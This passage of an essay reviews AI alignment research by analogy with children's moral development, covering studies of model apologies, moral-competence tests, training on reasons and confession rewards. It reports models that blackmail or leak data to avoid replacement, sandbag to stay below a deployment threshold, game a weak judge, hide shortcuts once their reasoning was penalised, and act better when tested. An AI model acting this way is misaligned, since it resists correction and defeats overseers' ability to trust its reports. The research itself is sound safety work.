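What a model does after apologizing would be better evidence. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Apology to Action* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

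The researchers told each model the result of an opening round it had not played, for instance that it had defected while its opponent cooperated. The model then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. After both players had seen each other's messages, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for their next move. The opponent was always another copy of the same model.

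Ufeoshi and colleagues collected 8,640 records of this kind from four models, using three sets of penalties. In 7,680 of them, the models received a made-up history of one earlier round, including who had apologised in it. The other 960 had no history, and in half of those an apologising model could take over some of its opponent's penalty points.

If apologies track responsibility, a model should apologise much more often after its own defection than after its opponent's. The second column of the table gives the difference between these two rates, in percentage points, for models that received a history. The other columns show how often each model cooperated on its next move, with and without a history.

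| Model | Apologies after its own defection, minus apologies after its opponent's | Cooperated after its own defection, having apologised | Cooperated after both defected, having apologised | Cooperated after both defected, without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +95 | 96% | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 | 99% | 99% | Too few cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
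| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini look the most like people who apologise for what they did and then behave better. But they apologised after nearly all of their own defections, so there are almost no defections without an apology to compare against. Someone who already knew how these models behave would learn nothing more from the apology, as was also the case with Nora's apology in front of the teacher.

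Claude's apologies were more informative. After its own defection, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. After its opponent's defection, the pattern reversed, and it cooperated 48% of the time if it had apologised and 68% if it hadn't. But whether Claude apologised depended heavily on factors unrelated to blame. It apologised for its latest defection about 70% of the time when the history said that both players had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% of the time when only Claude had.

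Mistral frequently apologised after its opponent had taken advantage of it. In all 30 such cases without a history, both copies apologised and then both defected. After both had defected, Mistral cooperated 94% of the time when it did not apologise, so its silence was a much better sign than its apology. The reason it selected for apologising was no more helpful. When the selected reason was to repair trust after its own defection, both players cooperated next about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral.

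Offering to take penalty points looks closer to repair than words do, but it did not reliably predict cooperation either. After its own defection, GPT-5.5 took some of its opponent's penalty points in 29 of 30 cases, and both players then cooperated every time. Mistral did so in all 30 and then cooperated in 18, while its opponent cooperated in only one. For Claude, both players cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of the 16 without it. The models also probably gave up nothing by compensating, since the transferred points changed no later payoff and the experiment ended after one more move. Nora, by contrast, gives up outdoor play she wanted when she rebuilds the tower.

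A model that sounds friendly and then defects may not have broken a promise. The prompts called cooperation "Option B" and defection "Option A", and some messages recommended Option A as a way to cooperate. In one case Claude apologised, proposed that both players choose Option A so that both would do better, took two of its opponent's points and then defected. It did what it had proposed, but it seems to have misread the game. In another case it proposed Option B and then chose Option A, which is harder to explain as a misreading.

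Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim that an apology caused the model's next move. The models chose whether to apologise, so something else in the situation could have led to both the apology and the move. Each model could also read its own apology before choosing its move, and may have chosen one consistent with it. Every model played against a copy of itself, so the results also do not show how it would treat a person or another company's model.

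The experiment is hard to compare with a real offence because its histories were assigned. No model had defected in the opening round, so each apologised for an act the researchers had invented, and a defection on the next move was not a relapse. The instructions also prompted the apologies by asking each model to decide whether to apologise. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore treat a gap between words and moves as a fact about behaviour and draw no conclusion about sincerity. Their experiment does show that very different conduct can follow the same conciliatory words, so users have to learn how well each model's apologies predict what it does next.

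### Imitating a moral answer

Researchers who ask models moral questions have a similar difficulty, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call the facsimile problem (*Nature*, 2026). A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Ida shows moral performance without moral competence when she is in front of the teacher.

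The problem is especially serious for language models because their training data contains most of the well-known moral puzzles and discussions of the answers. Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that researchers should test models with new cases they have not seen, designed so that guessing what people want to hear leads to the wrong answer. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

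Researchers should also ask the same question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. They should also change one detail at a time. A lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday instead of a Tuesday, so a competent model should change its answer only when the party is added.

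Researchers can also press a model to reverse its answer without giving it a reason to. Huang and Zhang did this with 240 short moral stories. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the remark. When the user only mildly disputed the answer, the difference was 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was swayed more by the mild dispute (15 points) than by the opposite opinion (3 points). Claude Opus 5 did not shift under either kind of pressure. A single test is therefore not enough, because a model that seems firm under one kind of pressure can give way under another.

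A reversal is not always a failure, since reasonable people change their minds about hard moral questions. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models gave up answers about moral disputes more readily than answers in mathematics when given plausible but wrong counterarguments. That may be partly because moral questions leave much more room for argument. A reversal is most clearly a failure when the user has only disagreed, without giving a reason.

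Most research has used less demanding tests than these. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found that all but one scored the models' verdicts. Only 41% checked whether those verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. In almost every study, the researchers picked out the morally relevant facts for the model.

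Somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can apologize for it, and the task can be much easier for a model that is told about the harm. Alice pointed out each of the chatbot's mistakes, and Ufeoshi and colleagues told their models who had defected, whereas Nora sees the blocks on the floor for herself. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues in 2025. On standard moral stories, models generally did better than people without expert training. On new stories that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people, though newer models may have closed this gap.

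The same methods could test apologies directly. A researcher could give a model a long task in which it makes a mistake that harms someone, but nobody complains. Some versions would change whether the model was at fault or how much harm it did, which ought to affect its response. Others would change only how angry the user was or how likely the user was to discover the mistake. The researcher would record whether the model reported the mistake, repaired the damage, and avoided the same mistake in a later task that looked quite different.

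If a model did well in many such tests, researchers would have some reason to trust how it would behave in similar situations. They would have to test what it did as well as what it said because, as Snoswell and colleagues note, a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it acts on them. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

Even full competence in this sense would not show that a model feels remorse. Haas and colleagues define competence by what a model's outputs are based on, and a model could meet that definition without feeling distress. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling in a model than in a child. When Nora looks stricken and hands Sam a block, we can compare her with other people, who have similar bodies and often feel bad when they act that way. A language model learned to write about remorse from people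 who felt it, so we should expect it to describe remorse convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Failing the tests wouldn't prove that a model has no feelings either, since a remorseful child can also be inconsistent or give in under pressure.

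## Training an AI on the reasons for good conduct

Developers can try to improve a language model's conduct without first settling whether it feels anything. They often train it to reproduce examples of correct responses, called demonstration data. But the same examples can fit several lessons, just as Nora and Ida earned the same praise while following different rules. Some developers therefore also train models on the reasons for good conduct, much as a teacher who uses induction tells Ida why Sam is crying.

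### Teaching different values with the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated the problem with preferences about cheese. Suppose developers want a model to favour affordable things, but their only examples are conversations in which an assistant prefers, say, cream cheese to Brie. The model could learn that preference for affordable things, but it could equally learn to favour things associated with America, or just certain cheeses.

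The researchers wrote two versions of a model spec, a document in which developers describe how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences about cheese, but one explained them by affordability and the other by American values. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that discussed the first spec, and another copy on documents that discussed the second. Then they trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

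In held-out tests on other subjects, the model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. So the cheese conversations helped, but the documents determined which value the models learned from them.

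A model gives up nothing by preferring cheap cheese, so Li and colleagues also tested models as agents that take actions such as sending emails. In these tests, the model handles a fictional company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger, but behaving well means accepting its replacement. The situation was new to the model because its training examples were single exchanges with a user.

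For these tests the researchers wrote a spec that explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. When the researchers trained models on documents about the spec and then on examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When they left out the documents and used examples in which the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers, the rates fell only to 48% and 14%.

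This is close to an AI version of the preschool experiment that would compare prompting apologies, explaining the harm, and doing both. Examples and explanations together worked best, as Xunzi would presumably have expected. But the explanations were not much like Hoffman's induction, which directs a child's attention to the person she hurt. Much of this spec is about errors the model itself might make. A teacher who took this approach with Ida would talk to her about keeping her temper and might never mention Sam.

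### Adding reasons or adding rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than detailed rules. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

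Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. The success of the subrules is evidence against the view that only reasons carry over to new situations. More detailed rules may simply cover more cases. A learner can also infer a reason from them. For example, a child who mustn't run near the blocks, the wet paintings or the sleeping baby may work out what these have in common.

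Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm, as a child might trip Sam up for running because nobody is allowed to run indoors. Qwen2.5 reasoned this way 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%, so subrules and reasons differed little.

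The documents also mattered less when the models had plenty of examples. The researchers varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to do as well as it did without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer if they did. But given enough examples with written reasoning, Qwen3 did as well without the documents. With that many examples, both versions almost never took a harmful action, so the tests were too easy to show which was better.

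This suggests that developers who have enough examples with written reasoning may not need separate documents. The reasons may still have mattered, because those examples contain reasons too.

### Refusing, and explaining the refusal

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some earlier Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers ran three tests that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

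They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refuses a very similar temptation. In one, the assistant inspects damaged ship propellers, and emails from staff suggest that it could sabotage a competing system before a test that will decide which system gets the work, but it decides not to. Even though the assistant behaved correctly in every transcript, this training only reduced misconduct to 15%.

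The researchers then generated new refusals by instructing the assistant to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant refused in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it said much more about its ethics and values. After training on the new set, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Not every reason in the new transcripts was moral. In one, the assistant decides not to alter performance data partly because it opposes deception and would be falsifying records, and partly because an email warns that unauthorised changes are grounds for termination, which is a reason Ida could have given. The instructions also told the assistant to be honest and to defer to people, so they changed more than the amount of explanation. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of giving reasons, but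 it does show that a model can learn surprisingly little from thousands of correct refusals.

In the most efficient training set, each conversation involved a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant itself faced no temptation. The table compares the results, with text measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

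| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice reduced misconduct as much as training on a set of refusals 28 times larger, but only when the advice was good. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training, so training the model to discuss ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself.

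### Why a better test score can mislead

The transcripts of refusals closely resembled the tests, so a model trained on them could learn to recognise that kind of scene and behave well in it. Ida does much the same when she sees the teacher look up. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the transcripts improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in held-out automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. They consider such training risky because it makes any remaining misconduct harder for developers to detect.

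Anthropic had used this kind of training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on these temptations. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. In those experiments, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct in an older version of the audit, beating the models trained on either the small or the large set of refusals.

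The result makes sense if giving advice to other people makes a model learn something more general. A model can base a refusal on details that recur in every test, such as a threat of replacement and a compromising email. The conversations with users cover many other problems, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, so a model that had learned only to spot a trap would not do well in them.

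### Memorising and internalising

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues used a large set of both to reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. They recognised that a model might merely memorise the constitution, much as Ida could learn to say "Sam is sad because I broke his tower".

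To check this, the researchers compared several experimental models on how well they recalled the constitution, how they answered open-ended questions about its values and how often they resorted to blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on the other two measures. The researchers concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing" what they had read.

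The check can't fully support even that cautious conclusion, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text might have improved recall and conduct separately. The researchers also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers about their beliefs depending on whether they were asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". Four-year-olds show a similar gap when they say that stealing is wrong but expect to enjoy it.

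Models' written explanations also leave room for doubt. In a typical response, a model that chose blackmail admitted that this was an ethical grey area but put its assigned goal first. After training on advice, a model in the same test considered five options and decided to accept its replacement. It wrote that blackmail would violate a man's privacy, manipulate him, put the model's survival above its integrity, and set a bad precedent. Raimond Gaita would notice that only the first two reasons concern the victim. A model could also have learned to write all four without any of them affecting what it did.

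Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a few scenarios, so a model that passes all of them might still do harm elsewhere. They worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. They add that other companies might get different results. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

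The tests measure whether a model resists temptation, so they provide little evidence about remorse. No model had to decide whether to own up or repair the damage after hurting someone.

### Attempts to repeat the results

A team at Google DeepMind adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a short list of good traits, trained the model on documents describing a world in which Gemini had those traits, and then trained it on conversations that displayed them. They gave the model four tests that differed from the training, including one in which it plays a therapist whose client keeps pressing it to agree with his delusions.

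Training on conversations improved the results in all four tests, though sometimes only slightly, and training on documents improved them in most. But the team spent many weeks unable to get documents to work, and some attempts severely damaged the model's general abilities. The early versions could recall the traits when asked about important values but did not reliably show them in conversation, which is the gap that the Anthropic researchers were looking for. The team did not compare training with and without reasons, so its results support the general method more than the claim that it works because of the reasons.

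The same team trained a model on conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification because a question is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Similarly, developers who trained a model only on conversations in which it owes the user an apology could teach it to apologize when it has done nothing wrong. They would also need examples in which the user complains but the model was right.

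OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result from an experiment with a model similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on roughly 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, including their reasons for not behaving badly. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AI systems that behave badly, and gave a third no such documents. Then they trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

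On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, and the one that had read about well-behaved AI systems scored highest. In more varied conversations, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well on most tests. When they acted as agents, neither could be distinguished overall from the third copy, which had read no documents. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI systems did better than the copy that had read about well-behaved ones.

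This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the benefits of their documents survived further training. However, their further training targeted harmful behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents were also mostly about fictional AI systems and weren't followed by demonstrations of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that documents alone did far less than documents and examples together. These results suggest that explanations can influence what a model learns from later training, but that their effect may fade if that training is unrelated to them.

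A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that a model might keep describing itself as nice while its conduct got worse. To test this, the reader proposed training a model intensively to pursue goals while also training it on the positive stories. If the model still spoke kindly but no longer acted kindly, the stories would have taught it only to sound kind.

### Rewarding an honest confession

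No training reliably prevents misconduct, so developers also want models to admit it. But punishing every harm that becomes known discourages models from confessing, as it does children. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty for confessing.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a prompt and then, when instructed, to write a confession about its answer. The answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

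A model that cheated in its answer can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep his gains. Few parents would let Ida keep a stolen biscuit and give her a second one for owning up, but the researchers want information from the confession and don't expect it to reform the model.

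Barak and colleagues explain why honest confessions should score better than lies. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. The model will score better by cheating. When it then has to report whether it cheated, a lie might fool the judge half the time. But the model can show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts this more than half the time, honesty will score better than lying. The argument works best for blatant cheating, which is easier for a model to prove than a subtle fault.

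The method worked well in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour.

Most of these failures seem to have come from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, just as Nora can't apologise for a tower she doesn't know she knocked over. Newer confession training made models more likely to admit clearly to what they had done, but the results were apparently worse in a test of deliberate underperformance. In that test, models were told that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed.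 They often admitted that they had submitted wrong answers but not that they had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but a person who admitted the act and left out the motive would have given a very incomplete apology.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. During training, it followed the instructions less often and fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

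If a person offended more and also confessed more, it would look like contempt for the victim. Here it follows from the training design, because the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Developers could use them to find and replace the weak judge, but the correction would then come from the developers rather than the model. If they penalised the model for what it confessed, they would give it a reason to stop confessing.

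Barak and colleagues describe another limit of confessions. Because a confession follows a fixed structure, a model might answer the researchers' questions honestly but never mention a problem they had not thought to ask about. Researchers may learn more about those problems from the reasoning a model writes while it works.

### Penalising what a model writes

Reasoning is only useful in this way if a model gains nothing by leaving things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that broke this condition. Google meant to penalize shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, but it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model could also avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

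Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

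Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was improving. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their typical features did, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. The real numbers may differ, since these features can appear even when the model hasn't taken a shortcut.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. There, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about them in the other run. The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any released model, but Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

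A milder version of this problem could affect training on reasons. If developers reward reasoning that sounds ethical, a model may learn to write it regardless of what it then does. Li and colleagues note that their documents can teach good reasoning without training directly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning might then remain more informative. Kutasov and colleagues switched off this reasoning in their main training sets, so they trained on explanations that the assistant gave openly.

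### Where the comparison with children holds

Children and models can both get feedback that fits more than one rule, as with the teacher's praise and the conversations about cheese. Such feedback is ambiguous regardless of what the learner feels.

Punishing disclosure also has a similar effect on children and AI models. The children at the harsher West African school usually lied about peeking, and Google's model mentioned its shortcuts less often once it was penalized for doing so. The children may well have been afraid, but the model need not have been, since silence would become more common as long as it scored better than disclosure.

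In both cases, an adult or developer who wants to hear about harm should not leave the one who reports it worse off for doing so. OpenAI's confessions method applies this more strictly than a family could. A mother can thank her daughter for owning up, but she should still make her give back the biscuit, because otherwise the mother would be neglecting the other child.

### Where it breaks down

Hoffman's theory of induction relies on sympathy and guilt, and nobody has established that a language model feels either. So when a model behaves better after reading reasons, researchers have no grounds for attributing the change to remorse.

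Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation may fall back on the text from its first stage of training, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly, and continue the scene as if it were a dramatic story. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this view, good stories work by changing what sort of character the model expects an AI to be. Nothing quite like this happens with young children. Nora would be just as upset about the tower if a new teacher called her Anna by mistake.

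A child also learns from people she is attached to. She wants her mother's affection and has to go on living with her after a quarrel, so withdrawal of love can hurt her badly and she may listen to a warm explanation. A model in training has no such relationship with the people who write the examples or design the rewards. They may care a great deal about how it behaves, but the model receives only text and a score. It would be a mistake to expect the wording of a spec to provide the benefits of a loving upbringing, or to assume that a model corrected thousands of times must resent the corrections.

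The remaining difference gives AI researchers an advantage over psychologists, who cannot raise the same child twice. AI researchers can train two copies of a model identically except for one set of documents, as Li and colleagues did, and attribute a consistent difference in conduct to those documents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to find out why a model starts hiding its mistakes, then change the cause and retrain the model.

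Even with identical copies, the results are only as reliable as the tests. OpenAI's researchers warn that documents about AI safety could make a model better at noticing when it is being tested without improving its behavior the rest of the time. A developer who reran the training would then see every copy improve because the copies behave better when tested, just as Ida behaves better when her teacher is in the room.
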